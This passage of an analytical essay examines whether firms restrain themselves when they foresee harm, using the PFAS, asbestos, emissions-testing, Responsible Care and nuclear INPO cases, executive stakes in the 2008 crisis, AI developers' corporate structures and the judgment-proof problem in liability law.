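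The main new evidence came in the late 1990s, when 3M analysed blood from the general American population and found traces of PFOS and PFOA in almost everyone. It told the EPA about the PFOS in 1998. Two years later, the agency concluded in a set of slides that PFOS posed no imminent health risk to the public but would be a serious concern in the future if production continued, because it persists and builds up in the body. EPA officials were still studying what the levels in blood meant. 3M therefore gave up a product before anyone had shown that it was making the public ill, whereas DuPont had refused to give up C-8 despite stronger evidence.

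However, the announcement followed negotiations between the company and the agency, according to the EPA (2000). Nobody can say what the agency would have done if 3M had refused. Once 3M had handed over its results, it could no longer hope that the contamination would stay secret. So π in the deterrence rule had risen sharply for any harm that the chemicals might later turn out to cause, and the possible victims included most of the population. The decision makes sense for a company that expected lawsuits and wanted to stop adding to its liability.

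There is little sign in the public record that conscience played a part, though it may have. When 3M executive vice president Charles Reich announced the withdrawal, he maintained that "our products are safe," according to Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001). A company that feared lawsuits would have said the same whatever its managers believed. 3M also kept selling PFOA to DuPont for 19 years after the 1981 birth-defect scare.

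Giving up PFOS probably did not hurt 3M much. American regulators put total production of the PFOS family at less than 10 million pounds a year (Auer, 2000, *PFOS Presentation to CMA*). That was less than a tenth of the weight of PCBs that Monsanto had sold in a year, though weight is a poor guide to profit. 3M also planned to develop substitutes, and it went on making other PFAS chemicals for more than two decades. In December 2022 it announced that it would stop making any PFAS by the end of 2025.

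3M stood to lose only the sale of an ingredient when it stopped making PFOA, but DuPont needed PFOA to make Teflon, and losing it threatened that whole business. So when 3M withdrew, DuPont began making PFOA itself. A withdrawal achieves little if someone else replaces the supply. 3M's exit from PFOS probably did more good, because 3M was the main American producer.

3M's departure also gave DuPont an obvious warning. The company that had supplied DuPont for almost fifty years, and knew as much about PFOA as DuPont did, had decided that the chemical was not worth making.

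In 2006 the EPA invited eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, to eliminate PFOA by 2015, and all eight agreed. The programme was voluntary, but it gave the main producers the same deadline, so none could expect to gain much by refusing. By the time DuPont gave up PFOA, it had a related chemical called GenX as a substitute, which later turned up in drinking water in North Carolina.

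## Are the well-known cases typical?

Lawsuits revealed most of what outsiders know about DuPont's 1984 meeting, and some of Exxon's and Monsanto's papers. A firm that drops a dangerous product before it hurts anyone has no victims to sue it, so nobody goes through its files. It may also keep quiet because explaining the decision could cast suspicion on products it still sells. DuPont's exit from CFCs and 3M's from PFOS are known because both companies announced them, but a chemist who talks managers out of launching a product leaves at most a few pages that nobody asks to see. Accounts of the famous cases could therefore all be accurate and still give a badly distorted picture of how firms usually behave.

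### What the record leaves out

Suppose that 100 firms foresee serious harm and 80 of them hold back. Of the 20 that carry on, ten end up in court. The public hears about only two of the 80 that held back. Anyone reading the public record would see ten firms that carried on and two that held back, and might conclude that five firms in six ignore what they know, when the true figure is one in five.

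But the public record could be the same if restraint were much rarer. If 80 of the firms carried on, one in eight of those ended up in court, and two of the 20 restrained firms announced their decision, the public would again hear of ten scandals and two cases of restraint. Luck played a large part in DuPont's exposure, so there may well be similar cases that never came to court. The objection is right that famous cases cannot show how common restraint is, but it gives no reason to think that restraint is common.

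Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont as an unlikely offender, so its case is good evidence against the belief that companies reliably restrain themselves when they foresee harm. The case doesn't show how often companies foresee harm and fail to restrain themselves, and Shapira and Zingales make no statistical claim about how often companies break environmental rules.

Hindsight causes a separate problem. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who had learned how it ended rated that ending as more likely than those who had not, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. A lawyer searching a company's files has the same problem, because he already knows which chemical turned out badly. If employees wrote 200 warnings and ten proved right, the lawyer could find an early warning behind each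 of the ten scandals. But for a manager who read one of the 200 at the time, the chance that it was right would have been one in twenty.

This objection is serious for cases that rest on a single worried memo, but it matters less where the firm had measured the harm or planned around it. Exxon's temperature forecasts and Monsanto's written expectation that its chemicals might wipe out several species of birds were more than stray worries, regardless of what happened later.

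### Three more notorious products

Leaded petrol, tobacco and asbestos are the other examples that people most often give of firms that knew.

| Product | What the makers knew | What they did | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | By 1924 workers who made the lead additive had died of poisoning. Public health experts warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison everyone else. | They halted sales in 1925 and resumed in 1926, after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The industry then funded most research on the additive's safety for about 40 years. | US regulators began to cut the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. |
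| Tobacco | In 1953 a chemist at R. J. Reynolds reviewed the published research and found that it tended to link heavy smoking to lung cancer. In 1963 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson called nicotine addictive in a private memo. | They promised in 1954 to put health above every business consideration, then disputed the evidence for decades. | Nothing has stopped sales. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay American states more than $200 billion over 25 years and to limit their advertising. |
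| Asbestos | By the mid-1930s manufacturers knew that the dust scarred workers' lungs. In 1943 a laboratory they funded found tumours in mice. | They kept control of what the laboratory published and went on selling. | Lawsuits drove the largest American maker, Johns-Manville, into bankruptcy in 1982. The US banned the last type in use in 2024. |

These histories look much like DuPont's and Exxon's, but they do little to answer the objection about selection, because adding notorious cases doesn't make the sample more representative. People remember all three products because they became scandals, and the most damning documents on tobacco and asbestos came out through lawsuits.

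Leaded petrol is a partial exception, because newspapers and officials argued about it openly from the start. It also shows how hindsight can make a suspicion look like knowledge. The makers knew that the concentrated additive killed workers, but in 1926 the danger to the public from exhaust was only a suspicion. The government's committee did not think the evidence justified a ban, but it wanted the research to continue. The makers' worst failing arguably came afterwards, when the industry paid for most of that research itself and the suspicion went unresolved for decades.

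### Garages in New York

A fairer test compares the conduct of every firm in a market, honest or not. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) did this for 11,423 licensed garages and other private facilities that test vehicle emissions in New York State, using the results of 28 million tests between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not attract customers by charging less, but they could do so by passing cars that should have failed, for instance by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer shortly before the test. Drivers were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car, and a loyal customer's repairs were worth far more than the test fee.

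Bennett and colleagues counted the rivals within 0.2 miles of each garage, then compared pass rates while allowing for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so a garage with one more rival passed about one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed.

More rivals might raise pass rates for innocent reasons, such as shorter queues that leave mechanics more time for proper repairs. Three further comparisons make cheating the likelier explanation:

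- Cars built before 2001 were easier to pass by erasing codes, because the rules let them take the test with more of their self-checks incomplete. Each extra rival raised their pass rate by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer cars.
- At 442 garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, having more neighbours did not raise the pass rate.
- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition did not significantly affect whether their cars passed.

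New garages reacted to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones, but they started out stricter. With no rivals, a new garage had a pass rate almost a percentage point lower than an established one, so it would become more lenient only once it had at least five rivals. Just 6% of the garages had that many. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the "race to the bottom", but their figures seem to support a milder conclusion.

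Other research on emissions has found similar results. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* reports that when a state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A study of carmakers described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* also linked fiercer competition to more cheating.

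Unlike the famous cases, this research can also be used to estimate how common misconduct is. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York, which estimate that 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail pass because of fraud. If that is right, inspectors were honest in at least half of the cases where they risked losing a customer by failing a car. They faced some threat of punishment, since New York revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended another 109 in 2010.

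The garages differ from DuPont or Exxon in two ways. One dirty car does very little damage, which makes cheating easier to excuse, and the garage's customers want it to cheat, whereas people who buy non-stick pans don't want the manufacturer to pollute a river. The study is better evidence of which way competition pushes firms than of how many would knowingly risk a disaster.

### Responsible Care

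Perhaps an industry can restrain itself collectively where single firms cannot. The American chemical industry tried this after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. The industry's polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one firm's carelessness hurt the reputation of careful firms too.

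In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to preventing pollution, but set no limits on emissions. Members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and although the association could expel a member, it had never done so for breaking the codes.

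King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the results with official data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Large and well-known companies were more likely to take part, as one would expect if they had the most reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to join. In the main comparison, members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Total emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to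 the firms outside it.

A stricter comparison, which looked only at how firms changed when they joined or left, found no significant effect in either direction. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) re-examined the question using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. They thought the stricter comparison was unreliable because it depended on the few plants that changed status. The official figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size were also poor, since a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

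The harder problem is that firms choose whether to join. If those that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by using pressures on a company's other plants. For example, strict rules at a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join, but would not directly affect emissions from its plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Since the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, that amounts to about four years of lost progress.

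Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. Estimates for roughly the same years suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. A plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and is easy to trace to the company, whereas a little extra pollution leaves the plant unharmed and is harder to trace.

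From 2005, the association required members to obtain certificates from outside auditors. Until then, firms had assessed their own compliance. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years. Certification may have had an effect too small or too uneven to detect. But the auditors' power to withhold a certificate was much weaker than a regulator's power to close a plant.

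### Why nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which had far more power over its members than Responsible Care had over its own. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees gave the first detailed account of how nuclear safety changed after the accident and judged self-regulation a surprising success.

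The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies and described its inspections in 2011. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20, many of them borrowed from other utilities, spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and analysis. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and told them every site's grade. Any chief executive whose site had a 4 had to explain the grade at that meeting.

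Bad grades also cost money because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. The insurer would probably consider withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO. The greatest threat comes from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because INPO tells the NRC about serious problems and the NRC can shut down a plant.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) established its reputation at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to order a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first report.

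INPO's own effect is hard to measure. Emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure have fallen since the 1980s, but the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all the firms join a programme at once. The case for INPO therefore rests on a plausible account of how it works and on episodes such as Peach Bottom, which is weaker evidence than the plant-by-plant figures on Responsible Care. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also questioned whether a body funded by utilities can judge them impartially.

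The usual explanation for why INPO worked better, if it did, is that one accident endangers every company in the industry. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives this as the reason utilities accepted INPO's authority. But chemical companies also shared a reputation, and Responsible Care still failed to reduce their pollution. When companies share a reputation, a careless one bears only part of the backlash it causes. Inspections, grades and insurance premiums penalize each utility for its own carelessness before there is an accident.

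King and Lenox, drawing partly on Rees, add that INPO had fewer members to watch and that government regulation limited competition between utilities. A utility that spent more on safety was therefore unlikely to lose customers to a cheaper rival, unlike a New York garage that failed too many cars. They also stress the importance of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In a later Tuck School of Business essay, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside pressure and impartial checking among the features that effective programmes share. Responsible Care added more impartial checking in 2005 but never had a regulator behind it in the way that INPO had the NRC.

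Nuclear safety also pays for itself more directly than cleaner air does. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A chemical company that reduces its emissions may gain only a slightly better reputation, which it shares with its competitors.

Offshore oil helps separate the effect of rules from the character of the companies. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission blamed the gap on differences in safety culture and regulation. American regulators had relied heavily on safety standards from the American Petroleum Institute, also the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the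 commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

INPO now has to win over companies that did not live through Three Mile Island. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place said that a serious event at any plant, including a newcomer's, would create problems for the whole industry. As of April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme, according to Camacho. Some of the others said they might join later, and one adviser said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its rules for very small reactors. INPO was also talking to many developers outside the pilot.

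The Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned to inspect plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends on the threat of a strict regulator, fewer inspections could weaken it.

### What would settle the question

To measure how common restraint is, researchers would need to choose cases by what firms knew, regardless of what happened afterwards. A good source would be the 11,000 reports that companies sent the EPA after it offered reduced penalties in 1991. Researchers could pick chemicals from these reports at random, including those that turned out to be harmless, and trace what each company did over the next ten years.

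To avoid hindsight bias, one group of researchers should grade the strength of the evidence available at the time without knowing whether the chemical proved harmful. A second group should record whether the company had a cheap remedy, how many competitors it faced and whether anyone outside knew of the danger. A random sample of about 100 cases in which the company clearly foresaw harm would estimate the share that held back to within roughly ten percentage points. Testing whether competition or a cheap remedy affected that decision would take several hundred cases.

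Companies that kept their findings secret would still be missing from the sample. Tax authorities solve a similar problem by auditing some returns at random, and a regulator with the power to inspect company files could audit randomly chosen firms in the same way. Without such audits, researchers can only study firms that volunteered information or were sued.

Companies have sold very few products that threatened the whole world, so even a perfect sample would contain very few. CFCs and fossil fuels might be the only ones.

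## Do longer horizons and personal stakes make executives more careful?

By the time the press took up the story of PFOA, most of the people who had sat on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired. One possible explanation for the affair is that managers would be gone before the consequences arrived and would not bear them personally. This explanation assumes both that people who look further ahead would prevent the harm and that managers would be more careful if a disaster could destroy their own fortunes. Researchers have tested the first claim on polluters and the second on bankers.

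### Do patient owners pollute less?

A company listed on the stock market reports its profits every quarter, and investors may sell their shares if profits disappoint them. The owners of a private company can ignore a bad quarter, so if short-term pressure causes pollution, private companies should pollute less than listed ones.

Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, compared the greenhouse gas emissions of American companies between 2007 and 2016. After allowing for industry, location, size and debt, they found that independent private companies emitted about a third less than similar public ones. Companies owned by private equity funds emitted no less than public ones. That also fits the theory, because these funds usually plan to sell a company within a few years.

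The theory had weaker support when Shive and Forster looked for signs of short-term pressure among the public companies, and they call this evidence mixed. Emissions were higher at companies whose share prices reacted strongly to surprises in profits, but the link disappeared once they allowed for other features of ownership and management. Staggered boards, which make it harder for investors to replace the people in charge quickly, had no effect on emissions.

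Private companies also differ from public ones in ways other than patience. In the energy industry, which produces most of the emissions, the most common kind of private company is a customer-owned cooperative. Among electric utilities, the emissions gap between private and public companies was only about a fifth, and half of it disappeared when Shive and Forster accounted for the age of the generators.

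### Why a patient shareholder may still prefer to pollute

Suppose that a shareholder is perfectly patient and cares as much about the next century as about next week. *Firm Ownership and Pollution*, a theoretical paper, helps explain why she may still vote against a filter. She pays for the filter in proportion to her share of the company, but she breathes no more of the smoke than anyone else. In a simplified version of the argument, she gains from abatement only if

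D / N > s × C

where D is the total harm that abatement would prevent, N is the number of people who share that harm equally, s is the fraction of the company she owns and C is the cost of abatement.

In the factory example, a $20 million filter would prevent $300 million of harm. If a million people share the harm equally, each suffers $300. A shareholder with 10% of the company would pay $2 million towards the filter to save herself $300, while someone who owned a millionth of the company would pay $20 for the same benefit and would vote for it. Anyone who owns more than 0.0015% of the company would pay more than she saves, so she would support the filter only if she cared about her neighbours.

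The formula does not include time. Patience makes an owner count costs the company will eventually pay, such as DuPont's settlements, but it gives her no selfish reason to count costs that fall only on others.

The selfish model seems to conflict with Shive and Forster's main result, since private companies tend to have a few large owners, who should pollute more under the model. Shive and Forster were testing a rival idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who expect scattered shareholders to feel little personal responsibility for what their company does. But greenhouse gases are a poor test of the selfish model. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the model applies better to local pollution, because the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide is spread over the whole world and even the smallest shareholder receives almost none of it. If large owners emit less carbon dioxide,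 conscience is a more likely reason than self-interest.

Aligning managers' interests more closely with shareholders' may even increase the harm. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and externalities*, give the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively and cause harm far greater than the damages courts will make them pay. Owners who find it expensive to monitor their managers tend to pay them by results instead, and the paper finds that such pay can encourage managers to increase production that harms society.

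### The bankers who lost their own money

Personal stakes ought to work better when the danger threatens the company itself. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people assumed bank executives had taken risks with other people's money. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested this assumption in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, using the shareholdings of the chief executives of about 100 American banks and other lenders.

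The chief executives had a great deal to lose. At the end of 2006, the typical one held shares and options worth more than eight times his total pay for that year. Their shares alone were worth $61.5 million on average, and they lost an average of $31.5 million on them over the next two years. A few very rich executives raised that average, and the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported selling no shares during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no transactions that any of them had used to hedge against a fall in the share price.

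Banks whose chief executives had the most at stake did worse in the financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each stake by how much the executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. Where that figure was one standard deviation higher, the bank's shares returned 9.6 percentage points less in 2007 and 2008. Banks did not do worse when their chief executives had large cash bonuses and options, which critics had blamed for the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think it plausible that the executives with the most at stake took risks they believed would make money for their shareholders and themselves.

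Other researchers still suspect that pay schemes rewarded executives for taking excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders, a hypothesis set out in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*. The executives' losses do not rule this out. An executive who loses $31.5 million of a $61.5 million holding is still rich, and the calculation leaves out whatever he had already earned in salary, bonuses and share sales during the boom. A shareholder's interest in a bank also differs from the public's, because deposit insurance covers some of the losses if a gamble fails. But none of this explains why so few of the executives sold their shares in 2007, when anyone who expected a crash would have had reason to sell.

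### What mortgage traders did with their own homes

Perhaps the chief executives were too senior to know what was in the mortgages their banks were selling. The middle managers who bundled home loans into securities and traded them knew the most. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked up those managers' own houses to find out what they believed.

"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" traced every property bought or sold by 400 people on the attendance list of the securitization industry's 2006 conference in Las Vegas. For comparison, it did the same for 400 financial analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. A trader might sell bad mortgages at work because his bonus depended on it, but he had no such incentive to buy a house at the top of the market. If he knew a crash was coming, he would sell his house,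 or at least put off buying a holiday home.

The traders instead bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones between 2004 and 2006, especially in southern California, where the boom was more extreme than around New York. House prices in Los Angeles then fell by more than 40%. The traders did significantly worse on their property than the analysts and lawyers, and traders at firms that fared badly in the crisis did especially badly. Many sold their newly bought houses between 2007 and 2009.

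Cheng and colleagues note that the traders were not subprime borrowers, so their own housing choices are weak evidence of what they thought of the worst loans. They add that a few traders may have bet against housing in ways that property records do not show. Lawsuits have also produced emails in which people who assembled these securities called them garbage. These emails have the usual weakness of lawsuit documents, but they also suggest that someone could despise a particular batch of loans and still believe that house prices nationwide would hold up.

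### Ignoring a danger and not believing in it

A larger or earlier penalty can deter a manager who knows about a danger, but it does little to deter one who thinks the disaster will not happen. Suppose the average bank chief in 2006 had put the chance of losing all his shares at one in a thousand. His expected loss would have been $61,500, which is small compared with a banker's pay. Doubling his shareholding would have raised it to $123,000, while persuading him that the chance was one in ten would have raised it to more than $6 million.

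The two states of mind are hard to separate because a belief can be both sincere and convenient. Cheng and colleagues cite work by the economist Roland Bénabou on how wishful thinking can spread through an industry until it becomes collective wilful blindness. In this kind of motivated disbelief, people sincerely doubt a danger partly because accepting it would be so damaging to them. A large shareholding could then strengthen such disbelief by giving its owner more reason to ignore bad news. The evidence on the traders' houses is consistent with this but does not prove it. Cheng and colleagues' tests cannot show why the traders were unaware, and even a perfectly rational person might have missed the bubble.

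Executives' conduct is a better guide than their statements to whether they took a danger seriously. DuPont moved women away from PFOA while telling the neighbours nothing, so its managers took the danger seriously at that point. Exxon's planners included global warming in their forecasts. It is harder to tell with the DuPont managers who met in Wilmington in 1984, because they agreed that low doses were harmless but also worried about being sued. DuPont's executives later put off a study until somebody sued them, to avoid a result they might not have liked.

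AI executives know that AI could be dangerous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it applied to list its shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the warning too brief and complained that the company was playing down the danger (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). But an executive can believe that AI is dangerous in general and still doubt that next month's model is. Whether the model goes on sale depends on that narrower judgment, which executives also have the most to lose by changing.

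### OpenAI's nonprofit

Many AI developers expect their systems to become dangerous within years, so delay weakens the threat of punishment much less than it did for chemical firms. At the 9.8% annual discount rate used for DuPont, a penalty due in five years keeps 63% of its value, while one due in 33 years keeps less than 5%. Most of today's executives could also expect to still be in their jobs when the harm occurred. Short horizons are therefore a weaker explanation for any recklessness at AI firms, although some of these firms adopted unusual legal structures partly to protect themselves from impatient investors.

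OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a business to raise money, capped what investors could earn from it and left the nonprofit's board in control. The board used that control in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff, many of whom had a financial stake in the business, threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

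This case is an imperfect test because the board did not say it had acted over safety. But it does show that a board with full legal authority over a company may be unable to use it if the staff can take their skills elsewhere. Staff are a check on a careless firm when they worry more than their managers do, but here they overruled the board, whose job was to put the mission before profit.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about a quarter and the right to appoint the directors, but OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns. According to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI had confidentially filed to list its shares by June 2026, though it warned that a listing "may be a while".

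### Anthropic before its listing

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and the development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty allows the directors to give up profit for safety but does not specify when they must. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, not the outsiders whom the company might harm.

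Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public purpose might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Any such effect is hard to see. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic sold the shares at $83 in November 2026 and expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale alongside it, and the price closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Investors may have valued the mission or expected it not to reduce their returns.

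The more distinctive safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company who elect a majority of its board. It gives some power to people who would not lose money by believing bad news, which is a sensible answer to motivated disbelief. But the trust's majority was fragile. A LessWrong post by loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*, describes a board of seven seats in early October, four of which belonged to the trust. One of the four was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust's governing agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check what it would take to dissolve the trust.

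### Who controls Anthropic now

Anthropic kept the trust when it listed, and it added a new share that gives the seven co-founders a majority of ordinary votes. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that majority.

| Class of share | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |
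| F | A company belonging to the co-founders | 50.1% of votes on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of most of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few limited matters |

Only class A and class N shares carry a right to any of the company's value. The trust's share has no end date, but the co-founders' special share lapses if the number of co-founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

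An investor who wants faster profits can now do little except sell. That removes one source of short-term pressure and leaves founders freer to hold back, but it does not give them a reason to. The same arrangement is common at technology companies that do not claim to be especially cautious. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Mark Zuckerberg has long had a majority of the votes at Meta, and its social networks still joined the race with TikTok.

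*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it acts mainly through the directors it picks. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the people with the most money at stake can override the disinterested trustees. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. In October its four members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank during the 2008 crisis.

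Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, or more than 300 times the average bank chief's holding in 2006. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the selfish motive to chase a higher share price, but a founder who plans to spend the money on good causes may still want a higher price in order to do more good. The bank study gives little reason to expect such large stakes to make the founders careful about a danger they have persuaded themselves is under control.

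Voting rights also can't protect the company from its bills. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. After the listing, it had enough cash to delay a model for some months, but in a long pause it would have to keep making these payments without income from new models. Some suppliers now have a further financial interest in Anthropic. Broadcom, which provides it with computing equipment and has offered to help finance it, bought about $1 billion of the shares.

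## Can liability deter a harm larger than the firm?

A company can pay its victims only out of what it owns. DuPont was rich enough to pay everything it eventually owed over PFOA, so its managers had some reason to worry about the whole sum, however far off payment was. But a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general AI models) might cause harm that costs many times what the company is worth.

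### The judgment-proof problem

In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), a person or firm is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages it could owe. Someone who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so he will treat the accident exactly as if it did $30,000 of damage.

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion is considering a project with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the firm can pay no more than the $10 billion it is worth, so its expected payment is at most $100 million, a hundredth of the expected harm. This is true even if the courts are certain to hold the firm responsible and collect the money at once.

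The gap leads to two mistakes. The firm will go ahead with any project that earns it more than $0.1 billion, though the project has to be worth more than $10 billion to make society better off. It will also spend too little on safety. If c is its spending on safety, it will choose the c that minimizes

c + p(c) × min(A, H)

where p(c) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, A is what the firm owns, H is the harm, and min(A, H) is the smaller of the two. Society would want it to minimize c + p(c) × H. A safety measure that halves the risk is worth up to $5 billion to society but only $50 million to the firm.

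The leading AI developers have much more to lose than the firm in this example. At the offer price, the shares of Anthropic's seven co-founders alone were worth about $140 billion, and bankruptcy would wipe that out. A developer worth $1 trillion could in principle take full account of a $1 trillion harm, but if the harm were $100 trillion, it would be in the same position as the $10 billion firm. Its victims would also collect far less than its market value, because most of that value consists of future profits that would vanish after a disaster. The victims would have to share the remainder with suppliers and other creditors.

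### Moving the danger out of reach

A rich company can also hand its most dangerous work to a poor one. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two of its former employees owned and ran. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, describe what happened next. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and its fumes sometimes stopped the traffic outside. Both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 by then and never paid. (Allied did not escape entirely, since a court fined it for its own discharges.)

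One case can't show how common this is. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They studied hazards that take many years to cause disease, which gives a company time to arrange its affairs before anyone sues. They linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small companies entered risky industries. This evidence is indirect, because a count of new firms doesn't show whether larger firms sent them the dangerous work.

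Alberini and Austin found a similar pattern in toxic spills between 1987 and 1995. Some states made polluters strictly liable for clean-up costs, so they had to pay even if they had not been careless. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt this rule, which at first made it look ineffective or even harmful. Once they accounted for this, strict liability seemed to encourage care and make spills less serious. But they also found signs that firms were moving risky processes to smaller companies, apparently to avoid liability.

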